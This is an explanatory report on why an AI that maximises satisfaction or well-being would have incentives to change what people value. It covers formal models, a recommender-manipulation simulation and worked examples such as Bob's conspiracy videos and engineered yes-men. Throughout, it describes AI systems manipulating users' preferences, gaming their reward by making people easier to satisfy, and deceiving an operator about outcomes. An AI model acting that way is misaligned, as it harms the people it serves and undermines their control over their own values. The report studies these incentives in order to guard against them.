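# Which values an AI that maximises human well-being would instil in people, and how to specify and audit them

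## Two ways to satisfy a want

An AI system whose task is to keep a person satisfied can either change her circumstances to fit what she wants or change what she wants to fit her circumstances. People do both for one another all the time, mostly without harm. For example, a friend may drive someone to the sea or talk him out of wanting to go. The choice becomes a design problem when an AI system makes it purely by which option yields more satisfaction.

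Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with Alice, a woman with health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. It is already unclear which request the assistant should obey. Now suppose that its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and that it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than endlessly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her, and Alice goes on eating badly, stops minding, and ends up truly satisfied. She now approves of what the assistant did, though she might well have found it horrifying when she gave the first instruction.

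An assistant taking the other approach would have found healthy meals that Alice likes and made them easy to get. This is slower than soothing her and can fail, because the food has to arrive, Alice has to eat it and her body has to respond, whereas soothing her requires none of these steps. The subject of this report depends on the distinction between changing the world to satisfy people's wants and changing what people want to suit existing conditions.

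### The basic terms

A person has a preference when they rank one option or state of affairs above another, as when Alice prefers a salad to a burger. Economists often infer preferences from choices, while Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use the word more broadly for any mental process, conscious or automatic, that makes someone like or dislike something. They also note that psychologists distinguish desire, which has a single object, from preference, which is comparative. The comparative sense is more useful for thinking about machines that have to rank outcomes.

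A value is something a person treats as important across many situations, and many of their preferences follow from it. Because Alice values her health, she has preferences about food, sleep, cigarettes and whether to live near a park. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a list of preferences leaves out much of what matters. For example, two diners may both order the salad, one for her health and the other to avoid harming animals. A system that has recorded only their orders has no information to predict that the first might accept lean steak and the second would refuse it.

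A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how they may be changed. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who harbour racist instincts and wish they did not. Alice's first instruction partly expresses a meta-preference, because she expects to want burgers and does not want to give in to that desire. The method of change can matter as much as the result. For example, someone might be glad to lose a craving through practice but appalled to lose it through subliminal messages.

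A reward function gives each state or action a number to represent what someone wants. Alice's might score a salad at 3 and a burger at −2. This has some mathematical justification, because a numerical utility function can represent any ranking of outcomes that obeys certain axioms of rationality, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount. But that result doesn't apply when a person cannot rank two things at all, and it doesn't cover rankings that change. After the soothing, the burger might score 3. Carroll and colleagues base their formal model of changing preferences on the possibility of such changes.

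A maximiser picks the course of action it expects to score highest on its objective. A simple example is a route planner that always chooses the road with the shortest expected journey. A satisfaction maximiser's objective is how far people's preferences are satisfied, including preferences it has produced. Including those preferences is a problem because, if Alice's new indifference counts for as much as her old worry did, the system can raise its score by making her indifferent.

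Value drift is a gradual change in what a person or population values that nobody decided on or approved. It can happen without AI. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people's core values form under the conditions of their early life, so a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. Alice, too, might have stopped caring about her health without an assistant, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change the assistant caused. Personalisation complicates this further. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that an assistant that targets a user's currently inferred preferences fails to account for changes in the user or in society, and that people's use of assistants can itself create feedback loops.

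### Ends, means and beliefs

A person can change what she asks for without changing what she values. Suppose Alice, who ordered salads for her health, stops ordering them. She may have read a good study showing that her condition has nothing to do with diet, or her doctor may have prescribed a drug that has the same effect as the diet. Either way, she cares about health as much as ever, and an assistant that brought her the study or reminded her about the drug helped her. Her values have changed only if she now cares less about health.

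Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity, and abstract values such as security, achievement or benevolence. Hunger can change a short-term want within the hour. A waiter's recommendation can change one too, and people don't mind. People also switch quite freely between means to the same goal. Values are more persistent and guide choices across many domains, so a system that changed one would change many other preferences with it.

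Franklin and colleagues draw on a related distinction from philosophy. Cognitive mental states, such as beliefs, describe what the world is like, while conative states, such as desires, concern what it ought to be like. A belief that doesn't match the world should normally be revised, but when a desire doesn't match, people normally try to change the world. A satisfaction maximiser has no reason to respect this difference, so it can correct an unmet desire as if it were a mistaken belief.

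The Alice story leaves open what the assistant changed. Carroll and colleagues group preferences, beliefs and emotions into one "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens. So "soothing" Alice might mean falsely persuading her that burgers are harmless, calming her fear while she would still want to be well if asked, or gradually making health matter less to her. Facts could correct the false belief, but the change in her values is much harder to object to, because she need not be wrong about anything.

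*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a case in which an AI system could mislead its operator without changing his values. The operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, use the resources this saves to improve the operator's life, and report that the friend is safe. If the operator trusts the report, he may well prefer what he sees in the second case. A designer could try to prevent this by scoring the actual state of the world instead of the operator's impression of it. That would not help Alice, because once she has stopped caring about her health, she likes the actual state of the world.

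Forbidding influence cannot solve the problem either, because, as Soares observes, any question a system puts to its operator will affect the operator in some way. Kanwal and Tran collect psychological evidence for this kind of claim. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching mortality rate, and after choosing between two options they often come to value the chosen one more. An assistant that faithfully supplied Alice with vegetables for a year might leave her with a taste for them. Teachers, therapists and anti-smoking campaigns change wants on purpose, often with everyone's approval. The soothing assistant differs because it changed Alice's wants to raise its score. Whether her new values should have authority over how it treats her is a separate question with its own tests.

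### What a maximiser would count

So far the objective has been to satisfy wants. An AI instructed to make people as well off as possible also needs an account of well-being, which is how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes this as what is ultimately, or non-instrumentally, good for someone. Wealth, an example from the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), does not qualify because it is valuable only as a means to something else. Philosophers mostly follow Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in sorting theories of well-being into three families.

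On hedonistic theories, a person's well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain in their life. A hedonist maximiser would add up pleasant experience and subtract painful experience. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, it would weight each by intensity and duration. What people want matters only indirectly, because the same effort produces more pleasure in someone who is easily pleased. By this measure, the soothed Alice does well until her illness causes her pain.

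The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul choosing between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster that feels some faint pleasure. The simple version of hedonism counts only the intensity and duration of pleasure, so it implies that a long enough oyster life is the better choice. Some philosophers accept this awkward conclusion. John Stuart Mill avoided it by holding that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, but philosophers have long disputed whether his view was still hedonism. The problem becomes practical with a powerful maximiser, which might be able to make people's lives somewhat more like the oyster's.

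Desire-fulfilment theories hold that the best thing for someone is what would best fulfil his desires "throughout his life", in Parfit's wording as *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* gives it. A maximiser based on these theories counts fulfilled desires, and it comes closest to the satisfaction maximiser of the Alice story. Whether the assistant has served Alice well depends on how we read "throughout". It has done a nearly perfect job if only her present desires count, but if her old desire to be healthy still counts after she has dropped it, soothing her leaves a large desire unfulfilled.

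According to objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment is similar. A maximiser would count how much of each listed good people have. If health were on the list, soothing Alice would not raise the maximiser's count of health. The AI might still find it useful to change what she wants, because people who long for friends and achievements are more likely to get them. Instilling those desires is therefore a sensible first step, and whoever wrote the list has already chosen which ones to instil.

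All three theories therefore give a maximiser some reason to change people's values, but they differ on which changes would increase well-being. In practice, the system could not measure any of these quantities directly and would have only ratings, clicks or answers to questionnaires. Researchers in positive psychology, who rely on similar self-reports, often assume that a life goes well to the extent that the person is content with it. A machine that maximised those reports would depend on the same assumption, and any error in it would matter far more.

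### Where the worry came from

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had watched a draughts program learn to outplay its author, raised a general form of this worry. He warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure it is the purpose they really want. Some people thought happiness was a safe choice. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise positive emotions from faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent one to produce as many of those emotions as possible. Soares points out that the easiest way to trigger the recogniser is to make vast numbers of small animatronic figures that mimic happiness. If the designers insist on real humans, the system may drug them. If the designers rule out drugs, it may stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.

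The natural remedy was to have machines learn what people want, so that nobody has to write the goal down, but this brings in the second route. Soares considers a system that models its operator, extracts the operator's preferences from the model, and rates outcomes by them. If the system also models how its ratings depend on the operator, it may give high ratings to actions that make the operator's preferences "easier to fulfill", because those actions lead to outcomes in which it has fulfilled them. In 2015 this was a deduction about a hypothetical design.

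Four years later the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* that something similar was already happening. Social media companies design their content-selection algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. According to Russell, the way to maximise it is to change users until they are more predictable, rather than simply to show them what they like. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably. In a 2019 interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, he said the algorithms "are trying to turn you into predictable clickers".

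Carroll and colleagues also credit Russell's book with the broader warning that a system optimised to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. This differs from the claim about social media, because a user who reliably clicks on whatever makes her furious is predictable but hardly satisfied. The claim about social media is also more demanding. It requires that algorithms Russell himself calls not particularly intelligent did better by changing people than by simply learning their existing tastes, which only evidence about real platforms can establish. The broader warning requires a capable optimiser with some means of influencing people and an objective that counts their new preferences the same as their old ones. Russell suggested, as Quanta Magazine reported in January 2020, that machines should learn people's meta-preferences, in particular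 which ways of changing their preferences people would accept.

The matter is somewhat urgent because current chatbots are already sociable and sycophantic. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) notes that developers typically tune models on preferences that users express in single interactions, which it suggests may explain this behaviour. Alice's soothing assistant also looks best when judged on a single interaction.

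Her indifference to her health is one value that a maximiser might instil, but this is a guess based on a story. The first question is which values such a system would choose to instil, which we call its target values. The second is whether those values are easy to maximise, since a want that is easy to meet may also offer little to gain. The last, practical question is how to choose a specification, the written or learned statement of what an AI system is to aim at, and how to check it, preferably before the people it describes have changed to fit it.

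## Why a satisfaction maximiser would change what people want

Several researchers have followed up on Russell's warning by studying recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products a user sees. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) examined recommenders that maximise long-term engagement, which can gain by making users easier to satisfy. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites the same incentive when discussing AI assistants that adapt to their users.

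The argument has five premises. People's values can change, and the AI can change them. It scores people's satisfaction by the values they hold at the time. Some of the values it could give them would lead to a higher score than the ones they have, and the gain is larger than any satisfaction lost in making the change. If all five hold, the highest-scoring plan includes changing people's values, so a maximiser changes them.

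### What each premise contributes

Hardly anyone disputes that people's values change. If they never did, the AI could raise satisfaction only by improving the world or by misleading people about it. If values changed but the AI had no effect on them, it would have to adapt to the new values but couldn't raise satisfaction by steering them. A program that schedules lorries overnight may have almost no effect on people's values, but a social media feed can influence them. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changing what a platform displayed affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences.

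The premise about scoring matters most to designers because they can change it. If Alice's assistant scored every outcome by her first instruction, soothing her would not raise its score. Scoring by present values is the easy default because users' feedback reflects the values they hold when they give it. There are other options, but in a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose evaluation counts and find faults in all of them.

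The AI would also have no incentive to change people's values if it could satisfy every attainable set of values equally well. In practice, more content is available for some tastes than for others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. An AI powerful enough to give people everything they now want would have less to gain from changing their wants. But if satisfying stronger wants produces a higher score, it could still gain by making people want things more intensely.

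Finally, changing someone's values takes time that the AI could have spent pleasing her, and she may dislike the process. If she would lose more satisfaction this way than she would gain from having new values, the AI leaves her values alone. Its choice depends heavily on how far ahead it looks, which is easiest to see in a formal model.

### A model in which the scorer can change

Researchers usually represent an AI's choices with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of world states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

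- S, the possible states of the world, such as whether Alice has a salad or a burger in front of her.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, such as Alice worried about her health and Alice unconcerned.
- A, the actions open to the AI, such as finding a recipe or soothing her.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in world state s and cognitive state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′.
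- R(θ; s, a, s′), a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state θ.

Alice's burger therefore has one score for each of her cognitive states. The model does not determine which score is right, so whoever builds the AI has to supply a rule for deciding.

The rule that matches a satisfaction maximiser is real-time reward, which scores each step by the cognitive state the person is in at that step. Over a horizon of H steps, the AI maximises the expected value of

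R(θ₀; s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(θ₁; s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(θ_{H−1}; s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

The horizon is the number of steps over which the AI adds up its rewards. Recommenders that learn by trial and error which choices earn reward (reinforcement learning) come close to this objective. They add up clicks, and each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time.

Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to an inaction baseline, in which the AI always does nothing. An AI's plan, or policy, influences a person if it makes the probabilities of her passing through the various cognitive states differ from that baseline. An objective creates an incentive for influence, in their sense, if every policy that is optimal for it influences her.

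"Doing nothing" is often hard to define. A video site has to show something, so Carroll and colleagues (2022) used a random recommender as a rough stand-in for no recommender. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for educational software may be a human tutor. By that standard, software has no special influence if it changes a pupil's interests only as much as a good tutor would, even if it changes them a lot compared with no teaching at all.

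### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the 2024 paper's main example, Bob's AI system can either show him conspiracy videos or do nothing. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or keep him one. If the AI does nothing, he returns to his natural state of mind by the next step. Nothing else changes, so the AI cannot please Bob by improving his circumstances. In each state of mind, Bob scores the AI's actions as follows.

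| Bob's state of mind | AI does nothing | AI shows the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts in his natural state. The first time the AI shows him the videos, he still hates them, so the AI scores −100. By the next step he is a conspiracy theorist, and each further showing scores 100. Over one step, influencing Bob scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10. Over two steps, influencing him scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, influencing him scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30.

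Over H steps, influencing Bob throughout gives a total reward of 100H − 200 and leaving him alone gives 10H, so influence gives more for any horizon longer than two steps. Influencing him only part of the time is worse than influencing him throughout, because waiting a step before starting replaces a reward of 100 with one of 10, and letting Bob recover loses 100 immediately and another 100 when he is converted again.

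Natural Bob would score the plan's three steps of videos at −300, while the converted Bob would score them at 300. Real-time reward uses the preferences Bob has at each step, and the AI controls which preferences he has.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can apply to a change that many people would welcome. Diana is tired, scrolling on her couch, and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is energised and wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Diana's trainer has the same incentive as Bob's recommender, so we cannot tell from the incentive alone whether a change is bad.

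Someone who favours real-time reward could say that Bob is better off converted, since he suffers one bad step and enjoys all the others. This assumes that Bob's scores before and after conversion are on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues give a case in which that assumption has a strange result. In one state of mind, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the other, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction in both, but influence puts her in the second state and keeps her there, so the AI influences her at every step except the last. How bad this is depends on whether her higher scores mean that her life is going better or only that she scores more generously.

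Bob's −100 may also seem too small. If he objects to spending years as a conspiracy theorist, his objection should grow with the number of years. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on outbidding each other forever. This is a reasonable answer if the Bobs are bargaining, but part of Bob's original objection is to the conversion itself. The model cannot record that directly, because its reward functions score actions and states of the world, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future models let people state such meta-preferences explicitly.

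### The general result

Bob's numbers are invented, so it matters how much the result depends on them. Carroll and colleagues prove their Theorem 1 for a class of simple cases with finitely many states and actions and no randomness. The person has two possible reward functions, an old one and a new one. She starts with the old one, and the AI can permanently switch her to the new one by taking a particular action in a state it can reach.

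Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an endless run, when the AI follows policy π starting from world state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state, s* the state just after the switch, and N the set of policies that never make the switch. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s*, θ_new) − max_{σ ∈ N} r̄(σ, s₀, θ_old) > ε.

Then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence once the horizon is long enough.

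A far-sighted AI will change a person's values if it can then get more reward per step from her than it ever could by leaving them alone. This comparison uses the best the AI could do with her values unchanged, so it already includes every improvement the AI could make to her circumstances. In the proof, the AI needs only a fixed number of steps to reach the switch, so the reward it loses by making the change is also fixed. The advantage afterwards keeps accumulating and eventually exceeds that loss. So for an AI that looks far enough ahead, the premise that the gain exceeds the loss follows from the premise that the new values score higher.

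The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. Real persuasion is gradual and uncertain, people have more than two possible sets of values, and they often change back. The theorem doesn't even cover Bob's case, because he recovers whenever the AI does nothing, so his example relies on the direct calculation. If his conversion were permanent, the theorem would apply, with averages of 100 and 10.

The theorem also assumes that distant rewards count as much as immediate ones, whereas many systems multiply each reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. With Bob's numbers and an endless run, influencing him yields more total discounted reward whenever this factor is above 0.55, so the AI would refrain only if each step of delay cut a reward's value by nearly half or more.

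The policy a system learns can also differ from the optimal one. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call manipulation of users "learnable" when a recommender has both the ability and an incentive to change their opinions. Such a recommender may still not learn to manipulate them. Kasirzadeh and Evans say it does so only if its choices differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

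They then ran a simulation to see whether a standard learning algorithm would find such a strategy. The algorithm recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. Articles from the opposing side made simulated users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 75%. With left-wing users, the algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out their leanings. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. This made the users more partisan, so the algorithm could then get more clicks by recommending left-wing articles. It exploited every type of user except the centrist.

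As with Bob, the algorithm incurred an early loss for a larger gain later. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose it because it provably converges on the optimal policy in a problem this small. Their result shows that an algorithm can learn to manipulate through trial and error alone, but not how often larger and less reliable learners would do so.

### Short-sighted systems

One possible remedy is to make the AI plan only a few steps ahead. Converting Bob produces no net gain in satisfaction over one or two steps, and a system trained on five-step episodes cannot learn a ten-step plan. A 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues gives this idea some support. A recommender with a long horizon shifted simulated users' preferences strongly towards one region of the preference space, while one that looked only one step ahead shifted them in the same direction but much less.

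The far-sighted recommender got more engagement than the short-sighted one, 7.49 against 5.71. But when the researchers evaluated the same recommendations by the users' initial preferences, the far-sighted recommender scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. They had designed the simulated users so that a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to change them, so these figures don't show how large the effect would be on real people.

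Some kinds of influence, though, bring the most reward in the short run. In another example from the 2024 paper, a recommender can offer a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait brings a higher immediate reward but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers later rewards. A system that looks one step ahead offers clickbait to any user who still trusts it, while one that looks further ahead offers news because it takes the later losses into account. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But if even a far-sighted system knows when the interaction will end, it may offer news until the last step and then switch to clickbait, because there are no later rewards to lose.

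A longer horizon can also make new kinds of influence worthwhile, such as encouraging addictive habits. Some influence is worthwhile only over a middle range of horizons. Suppose that doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step, while influencing the user gives -10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Over five steps, influence totals 4 and inaction 5. Over six steps, influence leads by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead for horizons of up to fifteen steps. Over sixteen, it trails by 15 to 16. A designer who shortened the horizon from twenty steps to ten to prevent another kind of manipulation would make this one optimal.

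Even telling which systems are short-sighted can be hard. A recommender may choose one video at a time, but base each choice on a prediction of how long the user's whole session will last. Its engineers then retrain the predictor on data from those choices, and repeat the process. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the same policy as planning over the whole session. They add that real recommenders meet such conditions only roughly.

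Short-sighted systems can also harm people without changing their values. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) models a recommender that chooses one of 1,000 videos each day and earns a reward if the user watches it to the end. Some features of a video appeal to the user's preferences, while others, such as cliffhangers, exploit irrational habits. The recommender always picks the video the user is most likely to finish.

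With full knowledge of its users, the recommender got them to finish about 77% of the videos it chose. But it left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of −2.4, where the alternative activity counted as 0. A recommender that chose the video each user would like best scored around 3, although users finished only about 46% of its choices. The users' preferences stayed fixed throughout, so preventing all changes in people's values would not solve this problem.

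### Influence without intent

All of this can happen without the AI intending to manipulate anyone. When a system learns by trial and error, training reinforces whatever choices led to high reward, including choices that did so by changing users' preferences. Bob's recommender could learn to show him the videos without any concept of Bob's mind. Kanwal and Tran give a similar example, in which a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment shows more and more short, highly stimulating clips, and its users gradually lose patience for anything longer.

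Carroll and colleagues also count accidental side effects. They imagine an AI whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. This objective has nothing to do with people, but if random behaviour happens to change people's values, every optimal policy will change them. By the definition above, the objective therefore creates an incentive for influence, though this stretches the ordinary meaning of "incentive".

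The broad definition has a practical use. Some researchers have tried to train systems so that they cannot take account of their power to change people, assuming that any remaining side effects will be fairly harmless. Carroll and colleagues note that this assumption appears to fail in many real settings, and they cite a simulated recommender from the same line of research as an example. But such side effects could move people's values in any direction, whereas a satisfaction maximiser moves them towards whichever values raise its score.

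## Which values would be easiest to maximise

Suppose an AI's task is to maximise whatever goal a person agrees to. This is a reasonable way of deferring to her unless the AI can affect what she agrees to, in which case it does best by getting her to agree to the goal on which it can score highest. Stuart Armstrong made this argument about AI systems told to satisfy human preferences.

Armstrong treats the instruction as a sum over possible utility functions, counting only those the person agrees to. Let a(u) be 1 if she agrees to utility function u and 0 otherwise, and let x be the outcome. The AI then maximises the sum of a(u) × u(x) over every u. If she agrees to exactly one utility function, the AI in effect chooses both a utility function she can be brought to accept and an outcome that scores well on it, and the sum gives no extra weight to the utility function she started with.

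*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine brings 1, and the child already knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who maximises reward therefore asks the mother. The child has chosen the answer by choosing whom to ask, although this looks like seeking advice. In another of the paper's examples, an agent about to play chess can arrange to be rewarded for its opponent's victory, and does so because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

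### Fanatics and yes-men

Armstrong describes two kinds of people that such a system might produce. An engineered fanatic has one fixed goal, which the AI picked because it is easy to achieve. For example, a man might care only that a certain lamp stays lit. The AI has to keep him supplied with bulbs, and nothing else that happens to him affects its score. A yes-man agrees to anything the AI suggests. He wants the lamp lit when the AI proposes light, but would want darkness if the power failed and the AI proposed that instead.

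The fanatic's exact goal depends on how the AI's designers happened to score different goals, so a small change in the scoring could make him obsessed with something other than the lamp. Armstrong observes that a wide variety of scoring rules would favour a yes-man, since he will accept whichever goal scores highest. The yes-man also copes better with bad luck, because a long power cut would ruin the AI's score if it had produced the lamp fanatic instead.

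People are easy to satisfy if they defer to an adviser about ends as well as means. A patient who takes every pill her doctor recommends still wants to get well, so the doctor can satisfy her only by curing her. If the pills failed, a complete yes-man would also agree with the doctor that being ill was fine.

### What makes a want easy to satisfy

The purest examples of easily satisfied values come from work on artificial minds, whose wants designers could choose from the start. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine a mind that prefers that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a particular red button at least once. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, considers giving everyone the preference that 2+2=4. It would be much harder to make a human care about any of these, but the examples help to identify what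 a maximiser would look for in a value.

A value is easier to maximise if satisfying it takes few resources. Pressing a button takes almost no resources, whereas curing a disease may take decades of work. It also helps if a want is satiable, meaning that beyond some point more of the thing adds nothing. Someone who wants a button pressed needs only one press, but someone who always wants a larger house than last year's will never be satisfied. As Shulman and Bostrom note, boredom and tolerance gradually reduce the pleasure people get from a repeated reward, so a maximiser would have reason to weaken both.

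A want is also easier to satisfy if outside events cannot easily frustrate it. Wars and bad harvests do not affect whether 2+2=4, and they barely affect whether there are fourteen stars. Wanting a pleasant feeling is also fairly safe if the AI can produce the feeling directly. But almost anything that happens can affect whether a desire to end poverty is satisfied.

An AI that has to satisfy more than one person does better if their wants are compatible. Tomasik imagines a universe with only two inhabitants. Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only about preventing them. An AI serving both can fully satisfy at most one of them. If it could make Dorothy love domino towers, it could satisfy both with one box of dominoes. Status is a more familiar example, because one person can rise in rank only if somebody else falls. A maximiser would therefore have reason to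 make people less competitive.

Finally, the new values should last. Bob's recommender had to keep showing him conspiracy videos or else convert him again. If people also wanted to keep their new values, the AI would not need to do this. But stability can conflict with the other features, since a fanatic is hard to redirect if his once-easy goal becomes difficult to satisfy. A yes-man avoids this conflict because he stays deferential even when what he defers to changes.

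### How the theory of well-being changes the target

These features suit an AI that counts satisfied wants. An AI that maximises pleasure might do better by increasing people's capacity for it. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution has left much room for this. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain. Natural selection would therefore tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. An AI able to redesign brains could make pleasure as strong as the worst pain, and let it continue after hunger or libido would normally be satisfied. It would instil whatever values kept people willing to go on receiving the pleasure.

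A maximiser of satisfied desires would aim for wants that are strong and easy to satisfy, and possibly for a great many of them. Tomasik describes two views that differ on whether the number matters. If the good lies in people having satisfied preferences, giving everybody the preference that 2+2=4 improves the world, and a thousand similar preferences improve it more. These extra preferences add nothing if the good lies in achieving what people already want. The philosopher Christoph Fehige defends a view of this second kind, anti-frustrationism, which holds that we ought to satisfy existing wants but have no duty to create satisfied ones. An AI that only counted frustrated wants would still do better by removing those that are hard to satisfy.

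Some philosophers deny that satisfying unreasonable desires, such as a desire to count every blade of grass on the lawns of Princeton, adds to well-being. Others count a desire only if the person endorses having it. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such conditions would prevent anyone from building minds with easily satisfied desires, because the designer could also make the minds endorse those desires, and could satisfy respectable desires for love or knowledge in virtual reality. This suggests that the AI would instil in people both a desire and approval of it.

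An objective list limits the AI more firmly, because the person who loves the lit lamp gains no well-being from it unless lamps are on the list. But the AI would still favour whichever listed goods it could supply with the fewest resources, in whatever form the list's wording allowed. Shulman and Bostrom cite an account on which the best achievements come from pursuing challenging goals through plans with ever more intricate sub-plans. Under that definition, the AI might give people a passion for compiling enormous railway timetables. They suggest that friendship, too, might reduce to constituents such as loyalty, mutual understanding and shared history, which one could then reassemble as efficiently as possible.

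### A worked comparison

Suppose that an AI serving one woman can leave her values alone, make her content with little, or make her fully deferential. With her current values, it can give her 60 units of satisfaction a year. If it made her content with little, it could give her 95 a year, after a single loss of 200 units while she changed. If it made her fully deferential, it could give her 100 a year, after a single loss of 300.

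| Values | Per year | One-off cost | Total over 10 years | Total over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60 | 0 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Content with little | 95 | 200 | 750 | 2,650 |
| Yes-man | 100 | 300 | 700 | 2,700 |

The AI does best by making her content if its horizon is ten years, and by making her a yes-man if it is thirty. Contentment gains 35 a year over her current values, which makes up for the 200 lost in changing them after a little under six years. An AI with a shorter horizon would leave her as she is. Making her a yes-man gains 5 a year more than contentment but loses another 100 in the change, so it becomes the better choice only after twenty years.

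Doubling the scale of her current values raises their yield to 120 a year, or 1,200 over ten years and 3,600 over thirty. Keeping them involves no loss, so they give the higher total at every horizon. Any multiplier above five-thirds has the same result, because it raises their yearly yield from 60 to more than the alternative's 100.

Yet after the doubling, the woman would still take the same job and turn down the same gambles. A utility function represents someone's choices just as well if we multiply it by a positive number or add a constant to it. Similarly, if we multiply the doctor's reward by twenty, it becomes 20 against the banker's 10, and the child choosing a career asks the father instead. "Easy to maximise" therefore has no meaning until somebody puts the different sets of values on one scale.

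Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a person considering marriage who knows he will prefer to be single if he marries and married if he stays single, so he will be dissatisfied either way. A maximiser could choose the option that leaves him less dissatisfied only if it could compare his married self's scores with his single self's, and their preferences alone don't provide a way to do that.

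### Putting values on one scale

Economists and philosophers have long had the same difficulty in comparing different people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) examines methods that rescale each utility function by a statistic such as its range or variance, in order to give different people, or rival moral theories, an equal say in a decision. When we add up fixed preferences, we need only a common unit, because adding a constant to one of them changes no decision. An AI deciding which values people will have must compare the total under one set of values with the total under another, so it also needs a common zero.

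The simplest method is equal range, which gives the worst possible outcome 0 and the best 100 on every set of values. Tomasik raises a difficulty with an agent whose life has only two possible outcomes, eating 62 cookies or eating 63. The sixty-third cookie is then worth 100 points, as much as the difference between a fulfilling life and days of torture followed by death for somebody else. If the range covers every conceivable outcome, this method strongly favours fanatics, because an AI can give a cookie fanatic his best outcome every day, while the woman's current values might fall short of 100 because their best outcome includes the end of all disease.

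MacAskill and colleagues reject equal range because it gives too much influence to all-or-nothing views. Their example is Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism with very high and very low limits on value, and has 1% confidence in an absolute ban on lying. Equal range makes one lie as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony. Sophie would therefore have to tell the truth to a murderer at her door, even if lying would save her family.

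They tentatively favour equal variance, which gives every set of values the same spread of scores across the available options. This reduces the influence of views like the ban on lying. But an AI that used it to choose people's values would favour wants that few options satisfy. If a fraction p of the options satisfy an all-or-nothing want, and its scores are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, then satisfying it scores √((1 − p)/p). That is 1 if half the options satisfy it, about 10 if one in a hundred does, and about 100 if one in ten thousand does. The AI would do best to instil a want that hardly anything satisfies except some easy action of its own, such as pressing the red button exactly 4,117 times.

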